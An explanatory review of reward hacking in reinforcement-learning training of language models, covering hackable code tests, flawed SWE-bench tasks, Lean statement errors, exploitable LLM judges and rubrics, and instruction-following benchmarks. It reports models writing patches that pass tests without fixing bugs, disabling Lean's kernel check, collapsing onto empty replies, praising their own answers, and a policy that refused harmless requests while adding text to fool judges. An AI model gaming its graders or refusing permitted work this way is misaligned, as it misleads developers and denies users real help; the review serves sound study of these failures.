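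In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 of these tasks without solving the problem. Rajan gave the models the issue, the tests and usually the first 30 lines of the reference patch. Rajan then ran the tests on each patch and compared the passing patches with the reference on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference on any input.

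| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The second column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs from the reference elsewhere may be a valid alternative. Some hacks were blatant, such as a Django patch that applied security settings only when the file names exactly matched those in the test. In R2E-Gym, a collection of similar training tasks, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks were hackable.

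An earlier version of the audit reported a rate of 28.6% for SWE-bench Verified, and other papers still quote figures from that version. Rajan later found that 3 of the 14 supposedly hackable tasks accepted only the correct fix, which the attacker had submitted as an exploit. The rates also depend heavily on the attacker, so tests that withstand a weak model may fail against a stronger one.

Ordinary coding agents submit wrong fixes much less often than a model told to attack the tests. Rajan examined the data used to fine-tune the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Developers had kept each example because its patch passed the tests. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference, 19.4% behaved differently from it on an input that the issue described, but many of these differences were harmless. A language model reviewed them and classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes, and a second model's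 review gave a plausible range of 6.4% to 10.5%. The figure was 5.4% in a sample of R2E-Gym training data and 2.3% in a sample from a newer NVIDIA dataset, but no person checked any of these labels.

One of the wrong fixes checked for the tests' random seeds and returned stored answers. Most of the nine wrong fixes in the NVIDIA sample had more ordinary faults, such as incomplete repairs. Fine-tuning on accepted patches therefore trains a model on some wrong code even without deliberate cheating.

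Rajan also tested graders for scientific tasks by damaging correct outputs, for example by scaling them or adding noise. Of 40 graders, 35 rejected every clearly wrong output outside their stated tolerance. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted a table where every location of the optimum was NaN. Attacks by language models had not found this error, so the two kinds of audit are worth combining.

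### Where SWE-bench Verified stands now

The benchmark's tests also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the implementation that a correct solution need not share. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions.
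- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. One task described a single bug in a function, but its tests covered two others as well.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which are ones that models often fail. It amounts to about 82 of the full benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If no model could pass these 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was already 80.9%. The next few points of improvement could therefore be a poor measure of programming ability.

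Models could pass some of the flawed tasks by remembering them. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced reference patches or exact details of certain tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned the version of Django that introduced it. In training, tests like this would reward a model for recalling the original code and penalize a correct solution that used a different name.

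Tests that accept wrong patches may also inflate scores, but this is harder to show. Across 134 public submissions, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Rajan found that most of this gap arises because the hackable tasks are easier to pass in general, and found only modest evidence that weak tests add to it.

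OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, mostly for similar reasons. In that audit, engineers named tests that accept incomplete fixes as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. The maintainers then repaired or removed 480 tasks for a second version, but Rajan could still hack 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

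SWE-bench Verified therefore poorly measures differences between current frontier models. It may still distinguish between much weaker models, whose scores are well below the range where broken tasks and memorization dominate, but a developer would still have to check whether those models had seen the tasks.

### Does training on weak tests make a model worse?

Zhang tested this directly with MBPP, which has about three tests per task, and its extension MBPP+, which adds about 105 more. Zhang trained copies of the same model with GRPO on 250 tasks, rewarding some copies for passing the original tests and others for passing the extra tests. Everything else was the same. Zhang did five 400-step runs with each reward, using different random seeds.

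Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and criteria before seeing the results. The main criterion was that training on the original tests should lose less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on other tasks. Zhang used 128 MBPP tasks and 164 HumanEval tasks for this comparison and scored every answer with the extra tests. The first model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and Zhang repeated the experiment with two others of similar size.

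For the Qwen model, 58.8% of rollouts earned a reward under the original tests and 50.4% under the extra tests, so the weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on the other tasks, the model trained on the extra tests was only 0.20 points better than the one trained on the original tests. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points worse to 0.74 points better, well inside the 1.5-point limit.

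A small audit before training predicted where false positives would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this share had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. On tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

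A false positive here means only that a program passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, which can also be wrong. So Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs, using written rules and a person's decisions about individual tasks. About 48% were real bugs, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The rest were mostly due to faults in the extra tests, inputs that the task did not allow, different conventions or time limits. The share was 69% under the first set of rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

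| Result | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the audit and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on flagged tasks, in points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Share of false positives that were real bugs | 48% | 45% | 63% |

The Llama figure for real bugs is the least certain because its audit was less thorough.

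### Why the damage was small

False positives, meaning wrong programs that passed the tests, did not become more common even though they were rewarded. In the Qwen runs, they made up about 15% of rewarded programs both early and late in training. The untrained models already wrote programs that gave the same wrong outputs and passed the original tests. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs with real bugs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

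GRPO also limits the effect of a false positive when the same group contains correct programs. Both get the same advantage, so the update doesn't reinforce the wrong program more than the right one. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so this protection was missing. Even there, training reinforced a bug specific to one task, with no obvious way to carry over to others. The "python" trigger in the previous section, by contrast, earned a reward on every sum.

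### Why the result may not hold for larger models or longer training

The experiment was small. Zhang's counts imply about 6,400 rollouts per run, or roughly three groups of eight for each training task. Egashira and colleagues used 20 times as many in the runs where models learned to exploit a scorer. Zhang's models also learned little. With either set of tests, accuracy rose by less than 3 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by less than 2 on HumanEval. The experiment could not rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the average gain.

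Zhang reran the DeepSeek and Llama experiments for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and false positives still did not grow as a share of the reward. This is fairly good evidence that the share does not grow within 800 steps for DeepSeek. The Llama experiment was less sensitive and would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. Both experiments used the same 250 tasks, so they don't show what happens when a model is trained on many more weak test suites.

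The size of the model may matter too. A model with a billion parameters mostly makes ordinary mistakes on MBPP, but a stronger one might work out what a test checks and write code for those cases alone, a method that works on many tasks. In Rajan's attacks, the share of hackable tasks rose from 22.4% to 57.8% when a newer model did the attacking, which supports this concern. However, Rajan told that model to find exploits, while a policy in training would have to discover them without that instruction, so the comparison doesn't predict how often training would lead to such exploits.

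Because MBPP's tasks are short, they also offer few ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. In a large software project, an agent may be able to read the tests, special-case their inputs or change files that affect them. Zhang's result is good evidence that natural errors in a test suite need not ruin a short training run, but it is not a reason to expect the same from a frontier model trained on long tasks.

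### When the proof is right and the statement is wrong

In Lean, a language for formal proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement expresses the original problem.

Suppose Beth shares her 96 cookies among 15 people instead of 16. Each person gets 6.4 cookies, but Lean accepts this proof that the answer is 6:

```
example : 96 / 15 = 6 := rfl
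```

Lean treats numbers as natural numbers by default, and their division drops the remainder, so a proof can be valid even though the statement it proves does not express the intended problem. Another common mistake is to include contradictory assumptions. Any conclusion then follows, so a model can prove the theorem without doing the intended mathematics.

Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof. Some benchmark statements were trivially true, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them. The remaining findings come from automatic checks and may not all be serious errors.

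In training, an impossible statement mainly wastes computation, since every rollout fails and GRPO provides no learning signal. A statement with contradictory assumptions is more dangerous. If a dataset contains many of them, a policy could learn to look for the contradictions, which would earn it rewards on every such problem. Developers can easily check for proofs that use only contradictory assumptions, but subtle mistranslations are harder to find.

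The risk is greater when a language model writes the formal statements. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into Lean before trying to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepts are correct. The ordinary answer checkers had higher precision on mathematics, although the proof step is far more rigorous.

The software around the kernel can fail too. On one task in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line work, Rajan found that an attacking model could define a custom proof command that turned off the kernel's check. The grader then accepted a proof that the kernel had never verified.

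## Can a language-model judge serve as the reward?

An essay, a summary or a piece of medical advice has no answer key, test suite or formal statement to check it against. Many replies can be good, and a reply can be accurate but rambling, or clear but incomplete. To train a model on such tasks with reinforcement learning, developers usually have a second language model judge the replies.

### Ways to get a score from a judge

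The simplest judge reads the question and the reply and returns one rating, say from 1 to 10, which the trainer rescales to between 0 and 1. The prompt includes no criteria specific to the question, so the rating can depend on length or tone as much as on content.

A reference answer gives the judge something to compare with. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the judge is told to give an answer 1 if it matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if it is somewhat similar in meaning and 0 otherwise. This scale is coarse, since a nearly complete answer and a vague one could both get 0.5.

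A third method uses a list of criteria, often called a rubric, for each question. The judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. Alternatively, the judge reads the whole list and returns a single rating.

A judge can also compare replies in pairs. Each reply's reward is then the share of the other replies in its group that it beats. A group of eight needs at least 28 comparisons instead of eight ratings. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that training this way took about six times as long.

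### Turning a list of criteria into a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write criteria for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

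The list for this question has seven criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which a reply meets by avoiding a mistake named in the list, have a weight of 0.9. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the reply meets, divided by 5.3, the total weight of the list.

Suppose the model writes two replies. The short one recommends 150 units and explains that a faster correction is risky. The long one works through the formula, discusses the patient's blood values, briefly mentions the risk and recommends all 780 units.

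| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Says that the values mean severe acidosis | 0.3 | no | yes |
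| Doesn't omit the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 | 2.9/5.3 = 0.55 |

The reply with the dangerous dose gets the higher reward, so GRPO would make it more likely and the safe reply less likely. Using the patient's data and naming the condition together earn 1.0, the same as giving the right dose, and are probably easier to learn.

A reply that meets every criterion gets a reward of 1 whatever the weights are. But a policy rarely starts out writing such replies, so the weights determine which incomplete replies training reinforces. Giving the safe dose a weight above 1.3 would put the short reply ahead. A stricter formula could set the reward to 0 whenever the dose is wrong, but then a group with no safe reply would provide no learning signal.

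### How often are judges wrong?

Most judges err by accepting too much. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested several judges on replies to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, comparing each judge's verdict on each criterion with the majority vote of three frontier models.

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly denied | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly denied |
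|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These are shares of all verdicts, so they understate the false-positive rate. For example, if the replies really met 30% of the medical criteria, Qwen3-30B-A3B marked more than half of the unmet criteria as met.

Some learned scorers instead reject too many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Training with such a model leaves many correct answers unrewarded, but the policy has fewer wrongly accepted answers to exploit.

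A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. That comparison did not involve training, but it suggests that a judge could become less reliable as the policy improves.

### When a policy finds a reply that always passes

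A judge that has the reference answer can still accept an empty reply. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the judge kept accepting them. Gupta and Joshi report that about 94% of the outputs became the same opening phrase, which introduces reasoning but contains none.

Gupta and Joshi describe a later study that trained a policy on MATH ten times against a judge that returned only yes or no. Five runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, which took over within about 170 steps. The runs used different random seeds, so failure was partly a matter of chance. If half of all runs collapse, three in a row will still succeed one time in eight, so a developer who tries a judge only once or twice could easily miss the problem.

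As with the "python" replies in the arithmetic experiments, this happens because a reply that always passes gets more reward than an honest attempt.

Training can also collapse late. Huang and colleagues, who audited the answer checkers in the previous section, fine-tuned a small language model to verify mathematics answers. It did well on a fixed test set, and for about 450 training iterations its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment of the same replies. Then the two diverged, GPT-4o's scores eventually fell steeply, and training collapsed. This did not happen with an untrained verifier or the rule-based checker.

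### Training on HealthBench

HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, for which physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Single rating as reward | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
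| Criteria written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Criteria worked much better than a single rating, but the benchmark's own criteria were no better than those a model wrote from reference answers. In another test, the importance labels made little difference. The score was 37.2% with them, 38.8% without them, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria.

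Some of the gain may come from training and testing on the same kind of scorer. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench replies, so a policy could benefit from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes in training and again in testing. Training on criteria beat training on a single rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by at most 7% on GPQA, whose multiple-choice questions have fixed answers. The two figures come from models trained on different subjects, so the difference is only weak evidence of this effect.

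HealthBench scores also depend heavily on the judge. When *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced the original grader, GPT-4.1, with Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hard subset than OpenAI had reported. Yet Gemma-4-31B agreed with individual physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

Other researchers have since trained on HealthBench too. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) split it at random into 4,000 conversations for training and 1,000 for evaluation.

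### How a bias in the judge affects training

A real judge has many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added one known bias at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with a judge's ordinary score as the reward, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the reply had a certain feature. The table shows HealthBench scores for the models trained on HealthBench data.

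| Bonus for | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| (before training) | 42.8 |
| Nothing | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 44.4 |
| Phrases of blessing | 43.2 |
| Praising its own answer | 36.1 |

Training improved the model by 4.6 points with no bonus, but made it worse when self-praise earned a bonus. A real judge's bias is probably weaker and less consistent than a fixed bonus of 0.5, so losses in practice may be smaller.

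Across two datasets and four biases, the policy exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation generally started earlier when the feature appeared in good replies at the beginning of training, and later when it appeared mostly in bad ones. This fits the result for trigger phrases in arithmetic, where a phrase spread if it tended to accompany correct sums. Wang and colleagues suggest that in the other two runs the feature was too rare for the policy to learn to exploit it in time.

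### Exploiting the criteria a little at a time

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for exploitation of judges with no added bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on criteria for medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the last check. They then measured the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three frontier models rejected.

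With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The medical result was about the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger policy didn't help.

The HealthBench score of the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. These results suggest that the rising share doesn't just mean the policy was running out of real improvements.

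The wrong credits, 53,447 in all, fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases, the reply met only part of a criterion.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the reply had left unstated.
- In 29%, the reply contained something related to what the criterion required, but not the thing itself.

The first kind can happen with the bicarbonate list, where one criterion requires the calculation and then a note about the lower dose. If a judge marks that criterion as met for the calculation alone, the long reply's reward rises from 0.55 to 0.68.

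GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. Replies that exploit the judge this way look normal, unlike replies that collapse onto one phrase, so a developer has to check individual criteria to find the exploitation.

### When the verdicts are right but the list is incomplete

A more accurate judge can't fix a list of criteria that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three frontier models to compare a model's replies from before and after it was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

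On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the lists was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. It is much easier to list what a reply should contain than every way it could go wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by changing the lists. They also ran each training setup only once, so the size of these changes may partly reflect chance. Judge bias probably doesn't explain the results, because language-model judges tend to favor longer replies, and here they preferred the shorter ones.

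*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes another such gap. Early models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added a criterion to every checklist requiring the reply to address the request directly, without unnecessary material.

### Does accuracy as a judge predict usefulness?

Testing a judge on a fixed set of replies, without a training run, would be convenient. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built for this purpose. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good reply out of four.

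RewardBench 2 then had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 replies on seven other benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the accuracy of its choices was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a model will do at best-of-n selection.

The score was a much rougher guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. The lowest-scoring ones gave worse results, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 worked about equally well. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. For this reason, some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all.

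One possible reason for the difference is that training changes the model's replies, and a reward model from another family may be unreliable on the new ones. In best-of-16, the reward model only ranks replies that the original model already writes.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. In PPO, a difference of 0.02 between the scores of two replies may be too small to outweigh the KL penalty, so the policy hardly changes. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that both the accuracy of a reward model and the spread of its scores affect training.

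The PPO results also come from the best checkpoint of each run, across several settings, so a reward model could still look good even if the policy exploited it late in training.

In a second example, a checklist judge was less accurate than two specialized reward models on most parts of the original RewardBench, but training on its preferences improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks tested. On FollowBench, which tests whether a model obeys every constraint in a request, this training raised the score from 71.4% to 75.3%. Training with Skywork-27B, one of the reward models, lowered it to 69.5%. But training with Skywork-27B gave much better results on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, so the better choice depends on the goal.

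A judge's accuracy still matters at the extremes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

But Liu and colleagues found that judges that agree with a trusted standard about equally well can still have opposite effects. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its ratings. Some of these judges reasoned before rating, and others rated immediately. The table shows their agreement with the gold standard on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

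| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard rating of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

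Policies exploited every judge that did not reason, though the larger ones took longer to exploit. The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold standard almost equally often, but only training with the fourth produced policies whose gold-standard ratings kept rising.

Those ratings were misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 replies from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the policy consistently refused harmless requests, then added text to convince the judge that refusing was correct. This fooled gpt-oss-120b, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that GPT-4.1 judges, the policy scored 89.6%, higher than Gemini 2.5.

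## Can a benchmark still measure a model that was trained on its scorer?

The Llama policy described at the end of the previous section fooled GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in its training. So a separate test does not always reveal what went wrong in training, and how informative a score remains depends on what training and testing have in common.

### What training and testing can share

If a developer trains a model on the test questions, a high score no longer shows whether the model can solve these problems or has only memorized the answers, such as 6 for Beth's problem. A low score is still informative, because a model that fails on questions it was trained on will probably fail on new ones too.

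More often, developers keep the scorer and train on other questions, as Lambert and colleagues did with GSM8K's training problems. New test questions rule out memorized answers, but they don't show whether the model has learned to benefit from the scorer's errors. The arithmetic scorer in the first section accepted 90% of correct replies and 5% of wrong ones, so it gave a model with a true accuracy of 60% a score of 56%. Suppose training only teaches this model to put its answer last, so that the scorer accepts every correct reply. The score rises to 62% with no improvement in arithmetic. If the model instead learns a trick that gets 60% of its wrong replies accepted, while its true accuracy falls to 55%, the score rises to 0.9 × 55% + 0.6 × 45%, or 76.5%. Comparing models by their scores requires the scorer's error rates to be the same for each model, and training on the scorer can change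 those rates.

A held-out scorer, which played no part in selection or training, can expose such a trick if it tests the same skill as the original scorer but makes different mistakes.

| What training shares with the test | Where a higher score may come from | What the score can still show |
|---|---|---|
| The questions and the scorer | Memory, the scorer's errors or skill | A lack of skill, if the score stays low |
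| Only the scorer | The scorer's errors or skill | That the model did more than memorize answers |
| Only the skill | Errors common to both scorers, or skill | Real improvement, if the two scorers err in unrelated ways |

### Instruction following as a test case

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model obeys constraints on its output. It has 25 kinds of constraint, such as a maximum number of sentences or a word the reply must contain, and a short Python function checks each one. Suppose a user asks how Beth divides her cookies and wants the word "dozen" to appear at least three times. The check could be:

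```
def check(reply, word, n):
    return len(re.findall(rf"\b{word}\b", reply.lower())) >= n
```

This function almost always detects correctly whether a reply meets the constraint, but it accepts the reply "dozen dozen dozen" because it doesn't test whether the reply answers the question.

Developers soon began to train models on these constraints. The Tülu 3 recipe used them as rewards, and NVIDIA combined them with synthetic instructions to make training data for its Nemotron-4 340B model. By mid-2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argued that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint. They released IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new kinds and 300 prompts based on unpublished user requests. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet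 scored below 50% on it.

That gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues chose difficult constraints, such as including two statements for every question in the reply. Their training experiments are better evidence. They wrote 29 more kinds of constraint for training, combined them with IFEval's 25, and attached them to ordinary requests from the Tülu 3 data. They then used GRPO to train Tülu 3 8B DPO, an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained on pairs of better and worse replies but not yet with RLVR. They call this training IF-RLVR.

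| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| After IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

The IFBench gain shows that the model learned something more general than IFEval's constraints. Training closed 59% of the gap to a perfect score on IFEval and 26% on IFBench, so IFEval still overstated how well the model would handle constraints it had not practiced. Meanwhile, the score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge rates replies to general requests, fell by more than a third.

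### Seen and unseen constraints

To see how much familiarity with a benchmark's constraints matters, Pyatkin and colleagues trained on their 29 new kinds of constraint plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. Accuracy on IFEval was highest with all 25, while accuracy on IFBench depended much less on how many they added. Some skills also carried over within IFEval, where accuracy barely changed when they left out every constraint on upper and lower case, or every constraint on format. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered accuracy more.

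They also varied the numbers inside the constraints. For example, they trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested with limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on separate ranges like these consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on the test range itself, and often better. The lower scores may not mean that models memorize numbers, since few replies run past 20 sentences and a limit of 30 therefore gives a model little practice in being brief.

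Testing on familiar constraints can distort comparisons between training methods. In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts and checks for GRPO and, separately, to build pairs of passing and failing replies for preference training. With both methods starting from Tülu 3 8B DPO, GRPO led preference training by 10 points on IFEval (89.7 to 79.7) but by only about one point on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3).

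Two models can even rank in opposite orders on IFEval and IFBench. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with IF-RLVR directly from the pretrained model and allowed to reason before answering, scored 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench. The trained Tülu model scored 4 points higher on IFEval but 9.5 points lower on IFBench, so a developer who relied on IFEval would have picked the model that is worse at unfamiliar constraints.

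### What both benchmarks leave out

IFBench has new constraints and new prompts, but its scorer, like IFEval's, ignores the quality of the answer. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a prompt asks for the most profitable price in a flower shop and requires at least 972 words, including "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model repeated the five words over and over. When GPT-4.1 rated how well replies answered the prompts without their constraints, it gave the original model higher ratings than the trained one on both benchmarks.

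Pyatkin and colleagues also tried a reward model that rates the whole reply. A reply that satisfied at least some constraints gained 1 point if its rating was above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFEval score was 86.1 and the IFBench score only 30. This run was shorter than usual, at 1,100 steps, so longer training might have improved the result.

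Training on constraints doesn't always make general answers worse. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge style and content. They used these checks to train a version of Tülu 3 that had previously learned only from example replies. Its IFEval score rose from 68.4 to 84.5 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. But that model had a lot of room to improve. A second model started higher on AlpacaEval 2, at 16.6, and slipped to 15.5.

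With only the code checks as the reward, Tülu still improved to 74.7 on IFEval but fell from 63 to 59 on CFBench, which has a broader range of constraints. Adding the judge to the reward raised its CFBench score to 72. A judge would generally add less than this, because about 78% of the constraints in this training data needed one.

### Better compliance, worse answers

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the problem by giving each reply to an IFBench prompt two scores. Constraint satisfaction is the usual check by code, and response quality is a judge's rating from 1 to 10 of how well the reply answers the request.

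Current frontier models could all answer the requests well without the constraints, but with them, the models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. Three judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation for one request an average rating of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but was rated 2. Artificial Analysis, a widely used site that compares models, bases its instruction-following score on IFBench's constraint checks alone, so it would count this reply as a complete success.

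To measure the effect of training, Yoon and colleagues applied IF-RLVR to Tülu 3 8B DPO and two Qwen3 models, each Qwen3 model with and without reasoning. On average across these five settings, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

Part of this fall could be because some constraints make good writing harder, such as having to start each word of a summary with the next letter of the alphabet. But quality also fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already satisfied the constraints before training. One prompt asked what a Python function does and told the model not to repeat any word more than five times. Before IF-RLVR, Qwen3-1.7B gave a clear explanation that met the limit. Afterward, its whole reply was "config", which also met the limit. The constraint can't explain that change, but the reward can, because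 both replies earned the same reward.

The loss was greatest for constraints on individual words, which the models had found hardest and learned to satisfy much more often, with the largest improvement of any category. Replies to these prompts also became much shorter. In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment, Tülu's score on the same category rose from 7.0 to 48.1, again the largest gain. If Tülu's replies changed in the same way, this gain is the least reliable evidence of useful skill among the IFBench results.

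### CALIF: rewarding plausible answers

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. For a request x, constraints c and a reply y, Bayes' rule gives

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The first term on the right is high when the reply satisfies the constraints, and the Python checks stand in for it. The second term, which IF-RLVR leaves out, is high when the reply is a likely response to the request alone. The third doesn't depend on the reply. For "Config", the first term is high but the second is low, because a capable model would rarely explain a function that way.

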